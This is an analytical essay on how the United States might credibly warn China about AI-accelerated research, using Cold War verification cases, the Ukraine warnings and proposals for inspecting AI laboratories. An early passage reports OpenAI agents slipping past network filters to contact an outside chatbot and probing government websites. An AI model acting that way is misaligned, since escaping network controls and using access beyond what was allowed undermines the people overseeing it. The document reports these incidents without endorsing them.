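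OpenAI went further in September, announcing a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that slipped past network filters on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that probed American government websites over the summer. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model.

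A rival can learn from acts that were not meant for it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that companies do not choose which of their visible acts others treat as signals, and need not intend anything by them. Acts aimed at other audiences can be better evidence for a rival, because the sender had no reason to stage them for it. OpenAI was probably thinking of customers, regulators and its own engineers, so Beijing has less reason to suspect a trick.

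The pauses are good evidence that the companies had trouble controlling their agents but poor evidence of AI acceleration, because a company would probably stop to fix such agents whether or not they had sped up its research. If Chinese analysts thought OpenAI had a 60% chance of pausing with acceleration and a 50% chance without it, the pause should raise their belief in acceleration only from 10% to about 12%.

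The pauses also reveal little about Washington's intentions, because the companies paid for them, not the government. If OpenAI's customers moved to another American company in the meantime, the United States gave up little of its lead. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. A Chinese official could conclude that OpenAI was far enough ahead for a short pause in August to do it little harm.

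Chinese observers do not always separate American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest quote a dissertation that found Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind as an extension of American power. Beijing's response to Amodei's essay followed the same pattern. An official who treats a chief executive's demand for chip controls as national policy ought to treat a company's pause as national policy too, though it would be easy to count only the hostile acts.

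The September pause may have produced better evidence than the announcement. It stopped OpenAI's most capable models from using tools, which they need to do research. The pause should have slowed research by about 23% if those models had made it 1.3 times as fast, and by half if they had doubled its pace. OpenAI's records could show how much its work slowed, though the company would have to allow for older models that kept running and for staff who spent those weeks on repairs. An American official who wanted to convince Beijing could start by asking OpenAI for those figures.

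## Evidence the rival can check for itself

If OpenAI did work out how much its research slowed during the September pause, an American official could easily give the figures to Beijing. They would fail Spence's test, since a bluffer could make up figures just as easily. But they could still persuade Chinese officials who had some way to check them.

Verifiable disclosure means showing evidence that the receiver can test and that could not exist if the claim were false. A bluffer could send a costly signal if it were willing to accept the losses, but it cannot make a verifiable disclosure because it doesn't have the evidence. The receiver therefore doesn't need to estimate what the sender would gain or lose, which was the hardest part of interpreting a pause.

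Little evidence is impossible to fake. Suppose a sender whose AI progress really is accelerating could produce a certain record half the time, and a bluffer could forge it 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 50, so seeing the record would raise the receiver's belief that the acceleration is real from 10% to about 85%.

Suppose an American company's AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians have tried to prove for decades, and the company sends the proof to Tsinghua University. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, so the Chinese mathematicians can confirm it without trusting the company. But they cannot tell from the proof whether an AI system found it or how much people helped, so it is only weak evidence of what the company's AI can do.

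The receiver also has to be able to test the evidence. A satellite photograph that an official brings to a meeting may be a forgery, so a distrustful receiver will treat it as little better than a verbal claim. If the official adds the coordinates, the receiver can take its own photograph of the place.

Genuine evidence can still mislead. If a company runs twenty comparisons of its research with and without AI and shows only the most impressive result, the receiver will draw the wrong conclusion, so it needs to ask for the other nineteen results too.

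### Why silence can count as bad news

A receiver can sometimes learn from a sender's decision to withhold evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately made this argument in 1981 about sellers who know the quality of their goods. If a seller can prove the quality or say nothing, but cannot lie, buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide. All but the worst sellers would therefore rather prove their quality.

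Suppose a sender's research now runs at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8 times its old speed, and the receiver thinks each equally likely. The sender can prove the figure without giving anything up, and it wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. If every sender stayed silent, the receiver would assume the average, 1.4. A sender at 1.6 or 1.8 would do better by showing its records, and that would lower the average among those still silent.

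| Speed the receiver assumes from silence | Senders that now prefer to show their records | Average speed of those still silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 1.6 and 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Economists call this process unravelling. Every sender with some acceleration eventually has a reason to show its records, so the rival could conclude that a government that gave a warning without evidence had none. But the argument depends on strong assumptions, and most of them fail for AI.

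The receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender, whatever its true speed, has no records good enough to convince an outsider. Senders at 1.0 and 1.2 can then stay silent and hope the receiver assumes they lack such records. After silence, the receiver's estimate of the sender's speed is about 1.31 instead of 1.0. A company could easily have a speedup of 1.4 and no proof of it, because research speed is hard to measure.

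Some evidence is too secret to show, as Churchill's decrypts were in 1941. If showing the records in the example harmed a sender as much as a 0.35 rise in the receiver's estimate helped it, only the sender at 1.8 would gain by showing them. A receiver shown no records would then estimate 1.3.

AI records can also help the receiver copy the capability. The most convincing proof that AI systems have sped up a laboratory's research would include what the systems did, what instructions they had and where people still stepped in, and a rival could follow the same steps. The laboratory with the largest speedup has the most to lose by sharing these records, so it could stay silent even though it has the most to report.

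Finally, the sender may want the receiver's estimate to be low. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A government that feared such sabotage would prefer to look slow, so its silence would suggest a large speedup. A receiver that doesn't know whether the sender wants to look fast or slow can learn little from the sender's silence.

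### The Kalahari test site, August 1977

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union gave the United States a warning that the Americans could check for themselves. In early August 1977, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), he asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging. The British prime minister, James Callaghan, received a similar letter. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* places the site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where the South Africans had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep.

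Washington had reason to suspect a pretext. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to the embassy in Tokyo, reported that the Soviet news agency TASS was accusing the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa develop nuclear weapons. The charge would embarrass the West at an anti-apartheid conference due to open in Lagos on 22 August.

The first American response was cautious. In *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, acting secretary of state Warren Christopher (1977) sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev on 10 August. According to the draft, the United States had "no evidence" that South Africa was developing a nuclear weapon or preparing to test one. In the draft, Washington also complained that Moscow had issued a press statement along with its message, and asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout, and anything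 else that would help the Americans form "an independent judgment". The archive's note on the draft suggests that Washington wanted the coordinates to aim its satellites.

American photographs settled much of the question within days. On 13 August, in the State Department memorandum *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Philip Farley (1977) judged it "probable" that South Africa had built an underground test facility, though he did not expect to be certain soon. The next day Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to the French foreign minister that American technical intelligence confirmed a facility with many of the features of a test site, and that Washington had to take the Soviet allegations "with the utmost seriousness" (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977). Carter privately told Brezhnev about the confirmation on 15 August, according to *S.A. action eases East-West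 strain*, NZPA's summary of a New York Times report.

The Americans may already have had photographs of the site when Brezhnev wrote. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, cite declassified documents that date the first American images to 4 July, a month before the Soviet message. The two could not yet say when analysts had examined the images. If nobody had looked closely before August, Brezhnev's message was useful mainly because it told the Americans where in the desert to look. A warning can do this even if the receiver barely believes it, because checking photographs takes little effort.

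The warning worked partly because it concerned physical structures. The shafts and the tower were in one place, and South Africa could not quickly hide them. Washington accepted only the part of the Soviet claim that it could see evidence for. Brezhnev had written that South Africa was completing a weapon, but the cable to Tokyo said only that the programme was further along than the Americans had realised and that they had no sign of an imminent test.

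The Americans could also check with their own satellites, so it did little harm that Brezhnev's message did not name his intelligence sources. This let the Soviets reveal less, although Bidgood and Potter think they probably still risked exposing a spy in South Africa.

Finally, both governments wanted to stop the test. They had worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons since before India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and more closely afterwards. The measures Brezhnev asked for would fall mainly on South Africa. The same photographs would have been much less persuasive, though just as accurate, if he had used them to argue that the United States should close its own test site.

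Farley's memorandum also applies the unravelling argument to a real case. He proposed asking South Africa to let foreign experts visit the site. If the South Africans agreed, he wrote, this would "undoubtedly" mean that the facility had some other purpose. If they refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation. The argument was fairly strong because South Africa certainly knew what it had built and could have shown it. But a country with an innocent secret, such as a site for testing conventional weapons, might also have refused.

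The South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) told its embassies on 26 August that the site was not for nuclear tests and that there would be no nuclear tests of any kind. Washington had little reason to believe the longer-term promise. Four days earlier, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski (1977) had given Carter an intelligence assessment in *Information Items* that no foreseeable circumstances would end the weapons programme. South Africa did later build nuclear weapons, but Bidgood and Potter still credit the two rivals with preventing the 1977 test.

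### American intelligence on Ukraine, winter 2021–22

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States tried to convince China that the attack was coming. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. officials repeatedly urged China to help avert war in Ukraine*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes half a dozen meetings over three months. The Americans presented intelligence on the Russian forces gathering around Ukraine and asked China to persuade Russia not to invade. Each time, the Chinese officials said they did not expect an invasion.

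At the first of these meetings, in November 2021, White House officials told the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, about the gradual encirclement of Ukraine, including the armoured units. An American official described Qin as "skeptical and suspicious". American officials said they learned after an exchange in December that Beijing had passed the information to Moscow and told the Russians that Washington was trying to sow discord. *US sought China's help to avoid Ukraine invasion*, a South China Morning Post report by Fromer, gives a similar account from one unnamed source.

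Both reports rely on unnamed insiders, and the American officials had an interest in showing that Washington had tried and Beijing had failed to act. Cyprus Mail's *China asked Russia to delay Ukraine invasion until after Olympics* (2022) summarises another New York Times report, which suggests that some Chinese officials knew about Russia's plans. If so, their disbelief may have been feigned. But according to the report, intelligence services interpreted the material differently, and it did not necessarily show a discussion between Xi and Putin.

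There is better evidence that many Chinese officials and experts were honestly mistaken. *Did China Know Russia Would Invade Ukraine?* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called American intelligence "a joke" on 19 February, and that an article widely shared two days before the invasion predicted no war. About 6,000 Chinese citizens were still in Ukraine when the invasion began. Qin later said that China would have tried its best to prevent the crisis if it had known, according to Pacific Forum's *Ukraine Conflict Déjà Vu and China's Principled Neutrality* (2022).

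China did not need to trust the Americans about Russia's troops. It had its own satellites to show the movements, as Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out in an analysis reposted in Hot Air's *Ukraine* (2022). She thought the Chinese misread Russia's intentions because they judged them by China's own military thinking, which prizes winning without fighting.

The troops were therefore physical evidence that China could examine for itself, as the Americans could examine the shafts in the Kalahari. But they did not prove that Russia would attack, because Russia might have gathered an army just to frighten Ukraine. Suppose Chinese analysts thought Russia would assemble such a force 90% of the time if it planned to invade, and 60% of the time if it only wanted concessions. If they had put the chance of an invasion at 20% before seeing the troops, they would raise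 it to only about 27% afterward.

Someone in the Chinese system did draw the right conclusion from the deployments. *Inside China's Embassy in Kyiv as War Broke Out* (Ding, 2026) is an unauthorised translation of a blog by a man who was apparently the embassy's spokesman at the time. Ding writes that he and the military attaché concluded early on that Russia was planning to attack the whole of Ukraine. Experts in China still assumed that the troops were there for exercises and pressure, and his superiors shelved the warning. He says anyone who insisted could easily have been accused of disrupting "unified decision-making". Ding wrote four years later, when he knew who had been right, so he may overstate his foresight. But his story resembles Stalin's treatment of his own agents in 1941.

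Distrust of Washington can't be the whole explanation, because Ukraine's government doubted the warning too. According to Ding, President Zelensky told foreign diplomats on 18 February that there would be no large-scale conflict. Pacific Forum notes that Beijing tended to trust Russia and Ukraine as insiders, and both dismissed the possibility of war. A government can reasonably weigh a rival's warning against the word of the two countries directly involved, even when both turn out to be wrong.

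The Americans also gave the Chinese a reason to suspect their motives. At the November meeting they told Qin that their sanctions on Russia would hurt China too, and warned him against helping Moscow evade them. Cripps had similarly mixed a threat with a warning in 1941.

The disclosures did not stop the war, but they gave Washington a record of accurate warnings that Beijing could check after 24 February. Such a record comes too late to support the first warning. Moscow also learned what Washington had told Beijing, though the harm was probably small because the CIA's director had already confronted the Russians with the same information. A sender that shared secret evidence from inside an AI laboratory could not assume the harm would be small, because the receiver itself might use the evidence to catch up.

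### What a rival can check about AI acceleration

The evidence for AI acceleration ranges from public products anyone can test to numbers only one company can produce. The table starts with the evidence a rival can most easily check alone.

| Evidence | What the rival can do alone | What it reveals about acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public models | Query them and test what they can do | Whether they can do research tasks, though not how fast their successors are improving |
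| Published research | Repeat the experiments | Whether a method works, though not how much the company uses it |
| Its own laboratories' experience | Time its researchers with and without AI | Whether acceleration is possible with the systems it has |
| Data-centre construction | Photograph the sites and estimate their size | How much computing power the sender is adding |
| Internal usage logs | Nothing, short of spying | How much of the research AI systems do |
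| Self-rated automation indices | Read the published number | What the company concludes about itself |

*A ranking original to this analysis.*

Public models are the easiest to check because the rival can choose the questions. It can give a model research problems that the rival's own scientists have solved but never published, so the model cannot have seen the answers. Success would show that the model could help with research, but not that its developer's researchers were using it well. The developer might also have a better model that it had not released.

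A rival can measure how much AI speeds up research by running its own experiment. Suppose a Chinese laboratory lets its staff use AI on a random half of 200 research tasks, and the tasks take an average of ten days without AI and six with it. If such tasks make up half the time in a project and the other half doesn't change, the project takes 80% as long, which is a speedup of 1.25 times. The United States could not have rigged this result, but it would describe a Chinese laboratory using the AI systems available to it. A laboratory that is six months behind may see no speedup where the leader sees a large one.

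Data centres are the closest equivalent to the Kalahari shafts, since they are large, fixed and visible from above. But they are poor evidence of AI acceleration, which doesn't include progress that comes from extra chips. A sender that reported acceleration and built no new data centres might even have a stronger case, if its models kept improving just as fast.

Usage logs bear much more directly on the claim, but the rival would have to get them from the sender, who could edit them first. An automation index, such as Anthropic's, comes last because the rival can read the number but cannot test it. Both would be more credible if the sender let the rival's experts examine the underlying records.

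The decisive evidence would be a change in the speed of research inside the laboratories, but it is also the hardest to check. Measuring it requires comparing two periods, with records of what the laboratory achieved, how many people worked on it and how much computing power they used. It also requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

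Outsiders see results late, with the effects of different causes combined. Suppose Chinese analysts find that American models are improving 1.5 times as fast as before. AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.5 would explain this, but so would a factor of 1.2 from extra chips and 1.25 from extra staff, since 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. The analysts could not tell from public tests which explanation was right. They might be able to tell from the companies' records, but a rival could also use those records to copy the companies' methods.

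Analysts disagree about how much a government can see of its rival's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can already detect and deter dangerous AI projects through intelligence work and sabotage, although they list surveillance of rival projects among the open-ended problems. They recommend more transparency into data centres. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, replies that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable proxies of progress, because better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data can matter as much.

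Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. American analysts could also overestimate China's AI efforts. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a surge in AI research when the government was only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

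The commentary also argues that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. This is a particular problem for a warning about acceleration, because if the warning is true, the receiver has less time to check it. If research ran 1.5 times as fast, a six-month investigation would span nine months' worth of progress at the old speed. The work is also spread over many laboratories and sites.

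The United States and China may not be equally able to observe each other's AI progress. According to the commentary, lax security at American laboratories made spying easier for China in 2025, while Chinese laboratories were harder to infiltrate but released many of their models openly. A Chinese official might therefore be able to check an American warning against stolen documents. Washington could hardly count on this, and the same theft could help China catch up. The commentary adds that spying could raise tensions and that a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower.

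A sender can still offer its rival something like the coordinates that Washington requested in 1977. It could name a released model, describe a set of research tasks and report how much time the model saved, so that Chinese laboratories could repeat the test. If they found the same saving, they would have good evidence that AI can speed up research, whether or not they trusted the Americans.

The sender could also make predictions with dates. It might tell its rival in December that, because of the acceleration, a public model would complete a certain kind of month-long project by June. If the prediction had an 80% chance of coming true with the acceleration and a 20% chance without it, a success would raise the rival's belief that the acceleration is real from 10% to about 31%. Several successes would add less than repeating the calculation suggests, because a single hidden cause, such as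 a large purchase of chips, could make all the predictions come true.

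## Offers of inspection and what they prove

A government that cannot send its evidence abroad can still invite its rival to inspect it. Suppose Washington told Beijing that Chinese scientists could visit an American laboratory and see how much of the research AI systems do there. Beijing would learn something from the invitation even if it declined, but it could easily read too much into the offer. Only the visit could show whether AI systems did as much of the research as Washington claimed.

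### Why a liar might not make the offer

An offer of inspection is evidence that a warning is honest, because the inspection could expose a liar. The evidence is stronger if a liar would expect the rival to accept.

Suppose an offer of inspection is worth 10 to a bluffer if nobody exposes it, since the bluffer appears to have nothing to hide. The bluffer would lose 30 if exposed, and inspectors would catch a false claim 80% of the time. If the rival is certain to accept, the bluffer expects to lose 22 (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30). If the rival has only a 10% chance of accepting, the bluffer expects to gain 6.8. It will make the offer whenever it puts the chance of acceptance below about 31%. A stake that the sender forfeits if inspectors reject the claim has the same weakness, because a bluffer keeps the stake if the inspectors never come.

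The receiver therefore has some control over how much it can learn from an offer. If Beijing usually turned down inspections, an American bluffer could safely propose one. If Beijing announced that it would send scientists to any laboratory Washington opened, the same offer would be much stronger evidence. The receiver's refusal is weak evidence about the claim, because it may not want to open its own laboratories in return.

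A sender can also rig the terms of an inspection. It can demand access to the rival's military laboratories in exchange, knowing the rival will refuse, and then take credit for openness. Or it can control what the inspectors see. Suppose a company has staged three of its twenty research projects to look almost fully automated. If the company chooses which three to show, the inspectors will see the staged ones, but inspectors who choose three at random have less than a 0.1% chance of picking all three of those.

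### Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, 1955

At a four-power summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air (*Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, 1955). He said this would protect both countries against a great surprise attack. He also admitted that the United States knew of no inspection method that could make certain a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons.

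Eisenhower told the delegates that he had been searching his heart and mind for a way to convince them of American sincerity, but the proposal was less spontaneous than he suggested. In a secret message drafted the day before, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles (1955) reported that American officials had been considering this type of inspection for some time. Military advisers agreed that the United States would gain more information than the Soviet Union. Dulles thought the proposal might also deprive Moscow of the propaganda advantage of its slogan "ban the bomb", and he insisted that nobody in Washington should hint that it was planned.

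Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, gave his answer at the buffet that evening. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, described the reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said the flights would only help the two intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, and would leave armaments as they were. He added that he was convinced Eisenhower was sincere.

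Eisenhower remembered the conversation differently a week later. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records him telling his advisers that Khrushchev had called the proposal impractical and mainly a propaganda move. By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev remarked the day after their conversation that some people at conferences made proposals they knew others would reject. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev replied that he had not meant the president. Both accounts are American, and Bohlen's is earlier. They agree that Khrushchev objected to the proposal but differ on whether he thought it was a propaganda move.

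Dulles's telegram is good evidence that Washington had not designed the offer to be refused, since officials who expected to learn more than the Soviets would had good reason to want them to accept. But the telegram also supports Khrushchev's complaint about intelligence. Although the terms were equal, American society was already fairly open, so Soviet planners had less to gain from flights over the United States than the Americans had from flights over the Soviet Union.

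The offer was also limited evidence of American intentions. A government planning a surprise attack would have had to let Soviet aircraft photograph its preparations, which is a real deterrent, but it would also have received photographs of its targets. A suspicious Soviet officer could reasonably think that a hostile America might make the same offer.

Khrushchev, though, had asked Eisenhower to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May, which would have put inspectors at ports and airports. Eisenhower said he would accept it if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev did not reply. In October the United States offered to extend the proposed flights to other countries, including American bases there, according to a chronology published online by ICAAD, an advocacy group. The Soviets did not accept that either. *Open Skies*, a study of the 1955 proposal, describes it as a test of whether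 the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. The refusal was informative by that standard, but a government that feared spying might have refused even if it wanted disarmament.

An American offer of mutual visits to AI laboratories would raise the same objection. Chinese laboratories appear to be harder for foreign spies to penetrate than American ones, so Washington would probably learn more from the visits than Beijing would. An offer to receive Chinese scientists and ask for nothing in return would avoid this problem.

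### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik, 1986

Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, some of them based in space. Mikhail Gorbachev worried that a country with such a shield could strike first and block the retaliation. Before the two met in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan responded by offering to share the shield, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

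The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) is the American record of Reagan and Gorbachev's meeting on the afternoon of 11 October. Reagan said the United States would immediately sign a treaty committing it to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Near the end of the session, Gorbachev said he could not take this seriously because the Americans were unwilling to give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said that sharing high technology would be a second American revolution, and that it would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits.

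Gorbachev was judging a large promise by how the same government behaved in smaller matters. By that reasoning, a generous offer can be worth less to the receiver than a modest one. If the receiver would value a generous offer at 100 but sees only a 2% chance that it will be honoured, the offer is worth 2. A modest offer valued at 10, with a 50% chance of being honoured, is worth 5.

His inference was reasonable, but it overlooked a difference in purpose. Washington withheld machinery partly to avoid strengthening the Soviet economy, while the purpose of sharing a shield would have been to stop Moscow from fearing a first strike. A government can want its rival to be less frightened without wanting it to be richer. The United States could likewise share a method for containing AI agents with China while refusing to sell it chips.

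The timing also hurt the offer. On 12 October Reagan and Gorbachev discussed a plan to eliminate large classes of nuclear weapons over ten years, after which either side could deploy defences. Reagan would have been out of office for years by then. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, he said again that the Soviets could have the system if they wanted it. Gorbachev wanted an immediate limit that would restrict both sides to testing space-based defences in laboratories for the ten years. Reagan's final text deliberately left out the word "laboratory", and the summit ended without an agreement.

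Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defenses because the United States would not even share milk factories. If Washington offered to share automated AI research, a Chinese official could make the same objection about rented chips. The American rule on remote access would make such an offer sound absurd. An offer to show Chinese scientists one laboratory for a week would be easier to believe, partly because Beijing could find out within the month whether Washington meant it.

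The United States eventually made an offer of this smaller kind about SDI. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Reagan administration had proposed letting scientists visit each other's weapons laboratories, and by June 1986 the Soviets had taken up the idea. In 1989 Washington invited up to ten Soviet specialists to a company laboratory in California and a government one in New Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Invites Soviets to Visit ‘Star Wars’ Facilities in Orange County* quoted the chief American negotiator as saying the invitation came "without conditions", though he hoped it would lead to visits in both directions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scientists Arriving Friday to Tour SDI Lab* reported that the Americans wanted to show how regular visits could give each side an early view of the other's research.

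The Soviets came that December. An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that they were "very pleased and interested", though a host could be expected to say so. The visit proved that the Americans would open two laboratories of their own choosing, but the Soviets could not learn from it what was happening in the others.

### When inspection reveals too much

Even a sincere offer of inspection may be too dangerous to carry out. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this danger is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspection that can catch cheating often also reveals information that would help an enemy in a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of inspection reveals enough to reassure the inspecting side without making the inspected side unsafe.

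Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If we ignore the discount that the states apply to future gains, the first state will keep the deal when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect a round that fails. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides, and the watching state can offer these savings as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying.

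Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If each round of cheating has a 10% chance of success, the right-hand side is 9, and monitors need to detect at least 39% of failed attempts. Suppose also that monitoring good enough to catch more than 60% would reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. Any detection rate between 39% and 60% will then work. But if cheating succeeds 20% of the time, monitors need to catch 94%, so no detection rate works.

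AI acceleration would probably raise *λ*, because a secret project would get results sooner. So if the warning is true, an agreement to deal with the danger would be harder to monitor.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons. Farley made a similar assumption about South Africa in 1977, when he treated willingness to receive foreign experts as a test of innocence. Iraq would have failed that test even though it had suspended its programmes.

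The trade-off can also affect the state that makes the offer. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American policymakers eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to secret American factories. A receiver can look for this kind of offer by checking whether the sender has prepared for it to be accepted. If it has, it should be able to name the sites, the dates and the rooms that inspectors may enter.

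The United States and the Soviet Union solved the missile problem by inspecting less. The Americans proposed close inspection of a single production site, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that inspections would do more to embarrass their military than to weaken it. The treaty followed in 1987. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead states that had expected deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

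AI acceleration is harder to inspect than a missile factory, because the records that would prove it could also help a rival copy it. The missile sensor suggests that showing results while hiding methods could partly solve this problem. Inspectors could learn how many days each task took, how many times a person had to correct the AI, and how many experiments ran without human help. Eisenhower's offer had a similar limit. It covered military establishments, but he and his advisers agreed that it excluded nuclear weapons design. However, inspectors who see only the totals have to trust whoever added them up.

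Coe and Vaynman suggest giving full access to a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. This would work in principle, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and the CIA's penetration of the UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee doesn't solve this problem for Beijing if Americans choose the evaluators.

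### What inspectors could examine at an AI developer

Most work on inspecting AI developers is about enforcing agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a deal. It assumes that political support is strong and that inspectors face a well-funded government that is trying to cheat.

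| Method | What it could show about acceleration | Readiness in November 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | How much computing power the research used | Possible immediately, given access |
| Measuring power use | When the chips were busy | Unreliable against a host that wants to deceive |
| Checking records of computing jobs by re-running some | That the recorded jobs took place | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
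| Interviewing staff | How people and AI systems divided the work | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |
| Analysing records inside a secure part of a chip | An agreed total, without exposing the records | Simple versions close, but perhaps not safe from a major state |
| Adding a guarantee processor to each AI chip | Which jobs ran on which chips | One version needs up to two years of design and testing |

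*Readiness follows Scher and Thiergart. The middle column is original to this analysis.*

The verification methods that were ready in 2024 depend on people entering buildings and asking questions. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. They point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. But the buildings inspectors enter may also hold a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

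Interviews would be especially useful for a warning, because researchers can describe how their work has changed without handing over the logs. If inspectors chose whom to interview and questioned them separately, a company would struggle to coach hundreds of people to tell a consistent lie. Employees may still be afraid to contradict their employer and their government, and those who own shares in the company gain if outsiders think it is ahead.

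Re-running jobs would confirm that the computing happened, but not that an AI system thought of the experiment. Power measurements would show even less, because a company that wanted to look automated could run thousands of AI agents on pointless tasks and the electricity readings would be the same as for real research.

Secure hardware is the most promising way to compute a figure that both sides can believe. Some AI chips can already run code in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps each party's data hidden from the other. The two governments could agree on a program that reads a company's research logs and outputs only the share of steps that needed human correction. This would stop the company from misreporting the figure, but the company could still give the program false logs. Scher and Thiergart discuss these environments mainly as a way to test models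 and warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a major state.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a more ambitious design, in which a second processor attached to each AI chip can make checkable claims about what the chip has done or will do. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both the chip and the processor. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security designs would be good enough, because companies build them for weaker attackers and hurry to release new chips.

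A rival would also fear a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in the design. Aarne and Petrie note that the US National Security Agency is suspected of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides either design the processor together and justify each choice, or each supply a processor for a device that locks if the two outputs differ. Even then, they want inspectors to watch the factories and test a sample of the chips. All this would require an international body that the two governments have not created, so it could not support a warning given this year.

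### Proving presence and proving absence

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as ways to increase confidence that another party is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". The inspector tries to show that something forbidden is absent, whereas a warning about AI acceleration needs proof that something is present. This makes some parts of the inspector's job much easier.

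To prove that a country has no secret training run, inspectors have to account for nearly every place where one could happen. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to spread a run across many modest data centres, so inspectors may need to watch even fairly small sites. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, inspectors who examine one in every thousand chips have only a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips slipped into production. To prove that AI systems are doing much of the research at one company, a sender needs to open only that company to inspection, without tracking the world's chips or proving that no secret laboratories exist.

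A host that has issued a warning wants inspectors to find as much as possible, whereas a host under a ban wants to hide its work. Inspectors should therefore worry about staged evidence, such as logs written after the fact or projects picked because they automate well. Choosing projects at random helps a lot. The sender could also give its rival a digital fingerprint of its research logs each month, which would expose any later change to the logs without revealing their contents. A company could still falsify a log before fingerprinting it, but it would have had to start lying months before the warning.

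The advantage shrinks when the claim is about speed, because inspectors then have to separate the effect of AI from that of extra chips and staff. A bluffer could make AI's share of the speedup look larger by hiding a second data centre. To rule this out, inspectors would again have to prove an absence, in this case that no undeclared chips contributed to the research. Some of the speedup could also come from better human ideas, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips.

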